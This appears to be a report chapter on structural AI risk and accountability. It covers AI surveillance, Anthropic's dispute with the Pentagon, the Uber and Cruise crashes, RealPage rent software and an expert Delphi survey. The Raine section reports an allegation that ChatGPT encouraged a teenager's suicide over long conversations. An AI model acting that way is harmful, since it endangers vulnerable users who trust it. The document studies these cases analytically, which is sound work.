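Besides identifying people with facial recognition, an agency can use language models to check what they write. Suppose a human censor costs $40 a day and reads 2,000 posts in that time, while a model costs $0.20 per million tokens and each post is 200 tokens long. Checking a million posts would cost $20,000 with human censors and $40 with the model, so the agency would no longer have to choose whose posts to check.

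In March 2025, TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model that flags sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and about police officers extorting money from business owners. A keyword filter would miss many such posts because they need not contain a forbidden word. Nobody has established who built the system.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, reported in December 2025 that large Chinese technology companies were selling AI censorship tools to other businesses. It also described the spread of AI through Chinese policing and courts. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted help with a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records and warn of movements by Uyghurs,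 a mostly Muslim minority.

These reports show that some officials and companies want to use language models for political control, and the cost of trying has fallen so far that it is unlikely to stop them. But a proposal is not evidence of a working system, and unlike the facial-recognition study, none of these reports measures an effect on unrest.

### Commercial data and American immigration enforcement

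In the United States, much of the relevant data comes from advertising. When a phone app shows an advertisement, it may send the phone's location to many companies bidding for the ad space. Data brokers collect and sell these records. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but several federal agencies have concluded that they can buy similar data from brokers without one.

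An advisory group to the US director of national intelligence concluded in a report declassified in 2023 that commercial data contained sensitive information on nearly everyone. The same year, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of the department's agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), had broken privacy rules in using purchased location data. One official had used such data to track coworkers.

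Smartphones and advertising auctions made this data cheap, and agencies were buying it before language models were very useful, so AI did little to create the market. But AI changes how much agencies can do with the data they buy. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help select people for deportation and track departures. In January 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported on another Palantir tool, which shows ICE possible targets on a map and scores how likely each address is to be correct. Some of the tool's data came from the federal health department.

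People can switch off location tracking on their phones, but they can hardly avoid appearing in health records. So Zwetsloot and Dafoe were right that privacy would erode, though AI has contributed more by combining and searching data than by collecting or selling it.

### The case for deliberate choice and the case for structure

Purchasing records are the best evidence that surveillance is deliberate. One contract signed in Heilongjiang was for a system covering 30 million people. Police bought more surveillance systems after unrest, which suggests they knew how they wanted to use them. Companies have announced sales to Saudi Arabia and Kuwait in press releases. The buyers and sellers could easily have foreseen that the systems might help suppress dissent.

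Governments facing the same prices have also made different choices, so falling costs alone do not settle how they use surveillance. The European Union's AI Act bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats. In 2024 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not pass it.

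The argument that AI surveillance is a structural risk starts from how widely the technology has spread. Strong democracies made more than twice as many deals for it on average as other countries, so repression cannot be the only motive. Police everywhere want to find missing children and catch thieves, and a system bought for that purpose remains when a less scrupulous government takes office. A weather app developer who sells location data wants advertising money and may never learn that an immigration agency bought the data.

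Chinese police contracts also paid for software that companies then sold to shops and foreign cities, which made surveillance more available to buyers the police had never considered. Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies, 1,095 of which had won at least one police contract. If an engineer or company had refused the work, another would probably have taken it.

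These arguments are about different stages of surveillance. Falling costs explain why so many governments can afford to watch so many people, but officials still decide whom to watch and what to do to them. Authoritarian entrenchment is therefore mostly misuse that a structural change has made cheaper. Privacy erosion is a better example of structural risk because much of the data is collected without any aim to repress, though brokers who sell sensitive data and agencies that ignore their own rules are still to blame for what they do.

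Results on the single-actor test are similarly split. A national government can change a great deal because it decides what its own police may buy, but one supplier in a crowded market can usually change little.

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's terms for the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the new language. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

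So Anthropic refused a contract term rather than an order to spy on anyone. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman who said the department "has no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The department's stated objection was to a company deciding what the military could do with its tools.

A contract that bans mass surveillance could restrict the department even if mass surveillance is already illegal, because the two sides might not agree on what counts. An agency that buys location records for millions of Americans and has a model search them may consider this lawful, while many people would call it mass surveillance. ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil liberties groups, supported Anthropic in a court brief that described how much data the department and other agencies collect and the dangers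 of applying AI to it.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", a designation that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts. An appeals court called Anthropic's refusal "the impetus for the determination" in an order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

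Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation two to one and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court will probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

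### Whether another supplier took the work

Other companies replaced Anthropic within months. On 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, by 2 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, as saying on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. The Maven targeting system had switched months earlier. Michael said its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster.

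The department had alternatives to Anthropic before the dispute began. In July 2025 it had chosen Google, OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic to develop AI for national security (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found from records released after a lawsuit that the military had wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, but this did not stop the department from using their employers' models.

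The example passes the single-actor test for military access to a capable model. Anthropic's refusal set the department's work back some months and changed little else about what its staff could do. It is less clear whether the example passes for domestic surveillance. Vincent's report does not show that anyone has used ChatGPT or Grok to monitor Americans, or that anyone would have used Claude to do so. The permitted uses of the replacements also depend on the terms their makers accepted.

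Anthropic had more influence in February than any supplier is likely to have again. Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying "solely" on one model, and he now wants several. Suppose each approved supplier has an independent 50% chance of refusing a particular use. With one supplier, the Pentagon has a 50% chance of finding one that agrees, and a firm refusal reduces that to zero. With four, the chance is 94%, and one firm refusal reduces it only to 88%. The suppliers could block the use only if all four refused, whereas Congress could ban it for every supplier with one law.

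## Investigations and court cases that name who decided

Anthropic publicly explained why it refused the Pentagon's terms, but companies seldom explain why they skipped a precaution. Investigators and courts can demand internal records and question the people involved, so they can test the claim that nobody is to blame for structural harms. This helps only if somebody publishes the findings, and the Pentagon had not published its findings on the strike on the school in Minab.

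Officials also tend to open inquiries where somebody already seems to be at fault. These cases therefore show that somebody can be to blame for a harm with structural causes, but not how often that happens.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about the crash nine months before the official findings. They believed the emergency brake would have prevented it if the engineers had left it on. As reasons for turning it off, they mentioned fear of looking worse than competitors and pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

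The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time the label changed. As a result, it did not predict that she would walk into the car's lane until 1.2 seconds before impact.

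Uber's engineers had weakened two safeguards. The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber's software also held back hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, because the engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent stops. If full braking could not prevent the crash after that second, the software only slowed the car gently and sounded an alarm.

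When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and moving at 43 miles an hour, or 19.3 metres per second. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and at that rate the car needed about 27 metres to stop (19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27), so it could not have stopped in time. If the brakes had reached that rate at once, the car would have hit her at less than 20 miles an hour instead of 39. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the actual reduction in speed would have been smaller.

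Volvo's system would probably have done better. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. The system's braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

So Zwetsloot and Dafoe were right that people had switched off a safeguard that might have saved her. But the NTSB attributed the decisions about braking to radar interference and false alarms, and its list of causes does not include competition. Both accounts can be true, since a car that keeps braking for no reason also looks bad beside a rival's. Commercial pressure is easier to see in Uber's staffing. In autumn 2017 the company cut the operators in each car from two to one and told investigators that this let it put more test cars on the road.

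### The operator, the managers and the state

Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

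This ranking fits poorly with the NTSB's own evidence. Its investigators cited decades of research showing that people are very bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and Vasquez had completed the route 73 times. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds it inexplicable that the NTSB stressed this loss of vigilance and then put the operator first.

Uber's managers had good reason to expect what happened. In the eleven months to February 2018, they caught 18 operators using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings unless somebody reported a problem. The self-driving unit had no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety. The Information, a technology news site, later reported that five days before the crash, a manager named Robbie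 Miller had emailed executives, including the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, to warn them about unsafe testing.

Arizona had let companies test self-driving cars without applying for permission. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that state bodies told investigators they had collected no safety information from the companies. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents before the deadly crash, although in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's car.

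The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver*, 2019). Zwetsloot and Dafoe had used almost the same image to argue for looking beyond the last person in the chain. In this case, people earlier in the chain had also made decisions.

### Who faced charges

In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County, Arizona, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She gave little explanation and decided eight months before the NTSB finished its investigation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so their claims never reached a trial.

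Prosecutors in Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) also made her responsible for the victims' economic losses.

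Vasquez was culpable, because she knew the company banned phones and could easily have put hers away. But she had no part in the decisions about the brakes, the staffing or the unwatched recordings, and nobody was charged for those decisions. Federal law also bars the use of the NTSB's report as evidence in suits for damages.

### Four questions about responsibility

The claim that a harm has "no culpable actor" runs together four questions:

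- Who caused the harm?
- Who could foresee it?
- Who had the authority to prevent it?
- Who could have acted otherwise at a bearable cost?

Several people and a faulty program together caused Herzberg's death, so it is harder to say who caused it than who could have foreseen the danger or who had authority over the testing. Uber could foresee that its cars would meet pedestrians outside crosswalks, since it trained its operators to look out for them, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. Its managers had authority over the software, staffing and supervision, and Arizona's officials could decide whether Uber tested there.

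Uber's later changes show that it could have acted differently. By the time it resumed testing, nine months after the crash, it had moved its radar to another frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which braking command took priority. It had also put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away.

The Hand formula, which compares a precaution's cost with the expected loss it would prevent, gives a rough check on whether a second operator was worth paying for. Assuming a wage of $30 an hour and a loss of $10 million per death, the operator was worth the cost if they prevented at least one death in every 333,000 hours. At 20 miles an hour, that is one death in 6.7 million miles, and Uber's cars had driven less than that when Herzberg died. A single death is too few to estimate a rate, but Uber could have reviewed the recordings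 from its existing cameras for far less than a second operator cost.

The crash fails the single-actor test, because a different decision by Uber alone would probably have saved Herzberg.

### Shortened tests: *Raine v. OpenAI*

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son during months of conversation, and that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o, the model he used. According to their complaint, Altman brought the launch forward to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google event the next day. They say this squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week, and that he overruled staff who wanted more time. Reporters had already described the one-week tests in 2024, so the parents' claim about them may be based on that reporting rather than on independent evidence.

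OpenAI denies responsibility. In November 2025 it replied that Raine had misused ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that his suicidal thoughts began before he used it. It also said it had tested the model thoroughly.

Even if OpenAI rushed the tests, the parents must still connect that to their son's death, for example by showing that longer tests would have revealed the danger. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, a fault that hurried tests could miss.

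A judge in San Francisco agreed in February 2026 to coordinate the Raine case with 11 other suits over ChatGPT and paused them all until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). In October lawyers filed four more suits and expected them to join the same proceeding. The claim about rushed tests remains an allegation.

State governments now make a similar claim. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The states accuse OpenAI of moving from one release to the next with too little safety testing, although they mainly allege that it made unfounded claims of safety. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they should not count as independent assessments. Florida had already sued in June and named Altman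 personally.

In a separate case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). But a company may be able to foresee that some users will come to harm without knowing which ones. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people a week at 800 million users. OpenAI published the figure after Raine's death, so it doesn't establish what the company knew when it launched GPT-4o.

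### A false report: Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's staff met officials the next day and tried to show them a video of the whole event. A poor internet connection interfered, and the staff did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise paid for that inquiry, but a later admission supports its central finding. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation,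 and agreed to a $500,000 fine under a deal that postponed prosecution.

Cruise was competing hard with Waymo, Google's sister company. Both had won permission that August to charge for rides in San Francisco at any hour, so Cruise had a commercial reason to protect its reputation. But Waymo worked under much the same pressure and kept its permits, and Cruise could have told a regulator what had happened without Waymo's cooperation.

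### Rents set by software: RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company, accusing it of helping landlords avoid competing with each other. They alleged that landlords supplied private data on their leases, which the software used to recommend rents to competing landlords. In January 2025 the department added six large landlords as defendants.

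Landlords who follow recommendations based on each other's data may end up charging higher rents without ever speaking to each other. For example, two landlords might each let 100 flats at $1,500 a month. If only one raises the rent to $1,600 and loses ten tenants to the other, its monthly income falls from $150,000 to $144,000. If both raise it and each loses two tenants, each earns $156,800.

This comes closer than the other cases to a harm that nobody decided on, because each landlord can say that it only followed a program's advice. *Operational Agency* deals with algorithmic price-fixing by treating a system's goal as evidence of what its makers intended, its predictions as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took. The Justice Department also relied on more ordinary evidence, quoting a RealPage executive who saw a "greater good in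 everybody succeeding" instead of competing.

RealPage denied wrongdoing. Under a settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, the company would pay no fine and admit nothing, but would stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents. It could train its models only on lease data at least a year old, and a monitor would check that it complied. The settlement is evidence that RealPage could make these changes, but it does not establish that the company broke the law.

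| Case | Who caused the harm? | Who could foresee it? | Who had authority? | Was there a bearable alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | Disputed | OpenAI, if staff asked for more tests as alleged | Altman, according to the complaint | Probably, by launching later |
| Cruise's false report | Cruise, by its own admission | Staff who knew about the dragging | Cruise's executives | Yes, by describing the whole event |
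| RealPage | RealPage and landlords, as alleged | RealPage and the largest landlords, as alleged | RealPage over the software, landlords over rents | Yes, by using public or older data |

The results of the single-actor test differ most in the RealPage case. A landlord with a few hundred flats could stop using RealPage's software without changing rents across a city, so its choice passes the test. RealPage's own choice fails because the company had about 80% of the market for such software, according to the Justice Department.

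### Accident or negligence?

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that calling a predictable AI disaster an accident hides negligence, because the word makes an obvious risk that people failed to take seriously sound like a surprise. He wrote that "a known side-effect is not an accident". His subject was human extinction, but the argument applies to smaller harms. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, similarly called Herzberg's death "predictable and avoidable".

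Krueger's view has some historical support. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reviewed disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They found that people had known about the hazards beforehand but that social, political and economic factors had kept them from acting. But they also warn against looking for one guilty person, because many accidents happen when every part works as intended. They think investigators should generally assume that the people involved acted in good faith on the information they had.

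Several readers replied to Krueger that calling something an "accident" does not excuse anyone. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the official commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah thought "structural", rather than "accident", suggested that nobody had done wrong. If he is right, Krueger's objection applies even more strongly to careless use of "structural". Shah later led the Google DeepMind paper that defined structural risks partly by the absence of fault.

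Replacing "accident" with "recklessness" also has a drawback. Rob Bensinger, another reader, expected researchers who do not feel reckless to conclude that the warning was not about them.

The most serious reply is that punishing one careless actor may leave the next one under the same pressure. Krueger largely accepts this. He worries that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

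### What changed after each case

The operator's conviction in the Uber case supports this reply. It came more than five years after the crash and removed none of the commercial reasons for using one operator instead of two. Uber had improved its testing long before the conviction, after it lost permission to test in Arizona and commissioned an outside review. It sold the self-driving unit in 2020. The NTSB found in late 2019 that Arizona had still not set up a process for approving tests on safety grounds.

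National rules changed more. From 2021, the federal road safety regulator required companies to report serious crashes involving automated cars. Cruise broke that rule by filing incomplete reports and paid a further $1.5 million penalty. The two federal penalties totaled $2 million, about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into Cruise.

California's suspension of Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash hurt the company far more, because it could no longer run driverless cars in the state. Its chief executive resigned within a month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, partly because of growing competition. The remaining companies kept competing, but each had seen that hiding a crash could get it shut out of a market, which gives them a commercial reason to be honest.

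In the RealPage case, governments tried to change the rules for the whole market. In October 2025, New York banned landlords from using software to coordinate rents, and California restricted shared pricing algorithms. These laws also cover RealPage's competitors, so a landlord who gives up the software need not fear that neighbouring landlords will buy a similar program elsewhere. It is too early to say how much rents will fall, if at all.

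OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT within weeks of the Raine suit. The controls may protect some children, but they don't give testers more time before a launch. A damages award might, if it exceeded the value of launching before Google. A legal minimum for testing would bind Google as well, so OpenAI would lose less by waiting.

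## Expert judgement and the limits of testing these predictions

The gravest dangers in the early writing, such as nuclear war or a flash war, have not happened, so courts and investigators have had none to examine and there is little direct data about them. Specialists can still estimate how likely they are, and researchers have begun to collect these estimates systematically.

### A panel of 272 experts

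In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions several times. Between rounds, members read each other's anonymized answers and reasons, and may change their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with three rounds, held between September and November 2025. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

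The panel considered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert rated only the ones they knew well. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a future in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

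| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

These five had the highest average severity, but the averages are so close that their order means little. "Competitive dynamics" covers companies and states that release unsafe AI systems because they are racing to deploy them. Inequality and unemployment, a separate category, still had an 11% chance of catastrophe even with precautions. The loss of second-strike capability had no category of its own.

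One expert compared AI with the car and chemical industries, and expected companies to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". Another thought developers could quite easily make the race less intense, for instance by jointly owning an insurer that polices its members, but was less sure about rivalry between countries. The panel's estimates are consistent with that optimism, since they put the chance of catastrophe from competition less than half as high if precautions are taken. But the panel assumed that many governments and companies would act together, so its estimates don't show that one company could achieve the same.

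The experts held developers of general-purpose AI and public authorities most responsible for nearly every risk. They rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, but at most moderately responsible. Saeri and colleagues compare this with aviation, where passengers face much of the danger and manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing it. They also warn of an "accountability sink", in which many people share responsibility and nobody acts on it.

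Some panellists disagreed with the majority. One argued that call centre operators who install chatbots, rather than the chatbots' makers, should look after the displaced staff. Such disputes are partly about values, so more data would not settle them. The ratings also combine duty, ability and causal influence in one score. The single-actor test depends on whose action would be pivotal, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not ask about this separately.

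### What surveys can and cannot establish

Repeated rounds help show what specialists believe and why, and remove disagreements that come from misreading a question, but they can't measure how often the predicted events happen. Experts may converge because they have learned something, or because they have read the same papers and each other's comments. The panel was also not fully independent of the early writing on AI races, since Stephen Cave, who co-wrote the 2018 warning, took part. His co-author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is among the study's many authors.

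Specialists in a danger may also overestimate it. Earlier research found that they often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Saeri and colleagues note that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but this is a loose check, since a forecast below 2% could still be within an order of magnitude of 16.6%.

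The word "catastrophic" also covers very different events. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the total would reach the $100 billion mark, even in a future that is good for most people. The estimates for individual risks also can't be combined as if the risks were independent. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, which under independence would mean at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030 (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The researchers warn against this reading because they did not ask about the combined chance and catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

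Repeating the survey every year would show whether opinions change with events. The last round closed before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and before the training pauses of 2026, and either might have changed the panel's view of competition.

### Reviews of recorded harm

Researchers who start from recorded harm tend to sound calmer about structural risk. In *How are AI agents used?*, published in March 2026, Merlin Stein of AISI examined 177,436 tools that AI agents use for tasks such as reading files, sending emails or moving money. Stein called the structural risks of agents "mostly theoretical" and wrote that they "have not yet materialised". These risks include many agents withdrawing money from a bank at once, or flooding an emergency phone line built for human callers.

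However, the conditions for such events are becoming more common. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show how often agents used a tool.

Stein's judgement is about agents, so it doesn't apply to every example from 2019. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says AI already affects labour markets and cybersecurity, among other things, but that the strength of the evidence "varies considerably". In November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found substantial harm from criminal misuse but "limited current harm" from a group of structural risks that includes changes in employment and education. It predicts that the effects of these risks will accumulate over time, so limited harm today is weak evidence about how much harm they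 will cause in the next decade.

### Why the 2019 predictions resist a verdict

Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave no dates, thresholds or probabilities, and they wrote that the impact of technological change is "very hard to predict". Their economic examples are also conditional. If AI never brings increasing returns to scale, the claim that such returns would favour big companies is untested rather than wrong. Without a threshold, two people can disagree about whether a market with three strong sellers fulfils the prediction.

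Even a precise forecast is hard to test when the event is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of nuclear war was 0.5% and that AI doubled it to 1%. The chance of seven years without a war would be 0.995⁷ ≈ 0.966 if AI had changed nothing, and 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.932 if it had doubled the risk. Seven years of peace are therefore only about 1.04 times as likely if AI made no difference. Someone who began 50% confident that AI made no difference should now be about 51% confident, and would need about 218 years of peace to reach 75%.

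One war would not settle the question either. On these figures, the chance of at least one war in seven years is 3.4% without the change and 6.8% with it, so a war would favour the second view by about two to one. The Delphi figures will be hard to judge for the same reason, since the panel gave an 83% chance that 2030 would arrive without a catastrophe from competition.

Near misses are more informative because they happen more often. If serious false alarms occurred in 10% of years without AI and 20% of years with it, seven years without a false alarm would be more than twice as likely if AI had made no difference (0.48 against 0.21). But governments tend to keep false alarms secret, along with their reasons for buying weapons or breaking into networks. Even where data are public, AI's effects are hard to separate from those of other changes, such as the rise in interest rates that complicates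 the evidence on young people's jobs.

Predictions about people can also change what people do. Cyberattacks did not surge in the months after the Five Eyes warning of June 2026, perhaps because the warning was exaggerated or because it led software makers to patch faster. A warning about a race can instead speed the race up.

The single-actor test is also difficult to apply because it depends on what would have happened if somebody had chosen differently. The estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay gained only two or three days comes from a computer model, because nobody can observe how 2026 would have gone without the delay.

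People also explain the same event in different ways. A Delphi panellist cited the death of Adam Raine as evidence about competition, arguing that rivalry pushes companies to build chatbots that keep users talking. Raine's parents, in their lawsuit, blame decisions by OpenAI and Sam Altman. Both accounts can be true. Krueger combines the two kinds of explanation when he calls most of the risk of human extinction from AI "structural", like climate change, and says the developers "should have known better".

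### Does structural risk predict anything?

One defence is that structural risk was never meant as a forecast. Clarke and Whittlestone argued that if structure is a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, because any risk can be analysed from that perspective. Kilian, in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024), agrees that "perspective" is the clearer description. He thinks measuring structural risk "seems implausible or, at the very least, difficult", and that forecasting has "critical limitations" where past data give little guidance. He prefers to explore what might happen through simulations and war games.

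Kilian proposes an index for tracking the forces behind structural risk. It would combine measures of how fast AI spreads, how far companies and armed forces build it into their work, how policy responds, and how much people depend on it. These all measure pressure, so the index could rise for years without showing whether any harm had followed.

The obvious objection is that a view compatible with every outcome explains very little. Competition can explain why a company cuts safety tests, but competition for customers or recruits can also explain why it adds them. The investor Marc Andreessen has made a similar complaint about a different subject, human extinction caused by AI. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), he argues that claims without testable hypotheses are speculation, not science.

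The defence is sound for the habit of looking at incentives, but not for particular claims about them. A doctor who asks every patient about their work isn't making a claim, but one who then blames a cough on flour dust at the bakery is, and may be wrong. The doctor would also have good reason to stop asking if the question never led to a correct diagnosis. Writers on structural risk also make claims that could turn out wrong. Kilian himself holds that the interaction of technology and society is "a more pressing and near-term challenge" to international security than accidents and misuse.

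A specific mechanism is easier to test. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Toby Pilditch argues that officials will turn to language models for their hardest decisions, where mistakes are difficult to spot. Because they see few mistakes, they will trust the models more and check them less. Researchers could test this by planting errors in a model's advice and measuring how often officials catch them as they grow used to it. Pilditch adds that the connections between structural risks can camouflage them. That may be true, but the theory becomes impossible to refute if missing evidence is treated as a sign of camouflage.

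Clarke later came to doubt the value of sorting harms by type. In a comment under his post with Whittlestone, he wrote that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often comes from a complicated mixture of all three. One could label each harm by what mostly caused it, but he found it unclear what "mostly" would mean and thought the labels added needless abstraction.

His doubt is well founded, because harm often cannot be divided among its causes. Suppose a crash happens because a company has switched off a brake to impress investors and an operator is looking at a phone, and correcting either would have prevented it. By that measure each cause accounts for 100% of the harm, and nobody can say that the crash was mostly due to incentives or to carelessness.

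### Signs that a forecaster could have fixed in 2019

Even so, anyone could have written down an observable sign for each example in 2019. The table gives one possible sign for each, to be checked at the end of 2026. The thresholds are illustrative, and they are easier to choose with knowledge of what happened after 2019.

| Example | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| Insecure second-strike forces | A nuclear-armed state publicly gives AI-aided tracking as a reason for putting forces on higher alert |
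| Cyber offence outrunning defence | The typical time from a patch to the first attack on unpatched systems falls by a larger percentage than the time companies take to install patches |
| Monopoly | One company earns more than half of worldwide revenue from AI models for three years running |
| Labour displacement | Employment falls by 5% in the fifth of occupations that researchers rated most exposed in 2019, while total employment grows |
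| Privacy erosion | The number of US federal agencies that buy location data without a warrant doubles |
| Safety cuts | Developers weaken published safeguards more often in the three months after a rival's major release than at other times |
| Autonomous weapons | A government orders weapons that choose their own targets and cites a rival's as the reason |
| Flash war | An official inquiry finds that automated systems on both sides exchanged attacks before any commander approved a reply |
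| Interstate race | A government cites a rival country when it drops or delays a safety rule for AI |
| Authoritarian entrenchment | Protest movements succeed less often than before in countries that bought AI surveillance, compared with similar countries that did not |

The absence of some signs would be stronger evidence than the absence of others. A 5% fall in employment would show up in payroll records even if employers didn't discuss it. But three of the signs depend on governments stating their reasons, which they can hide or misrepresent. The sign for flash war is the rare event itself, so seven years without one would be only weak evidence against the risk.

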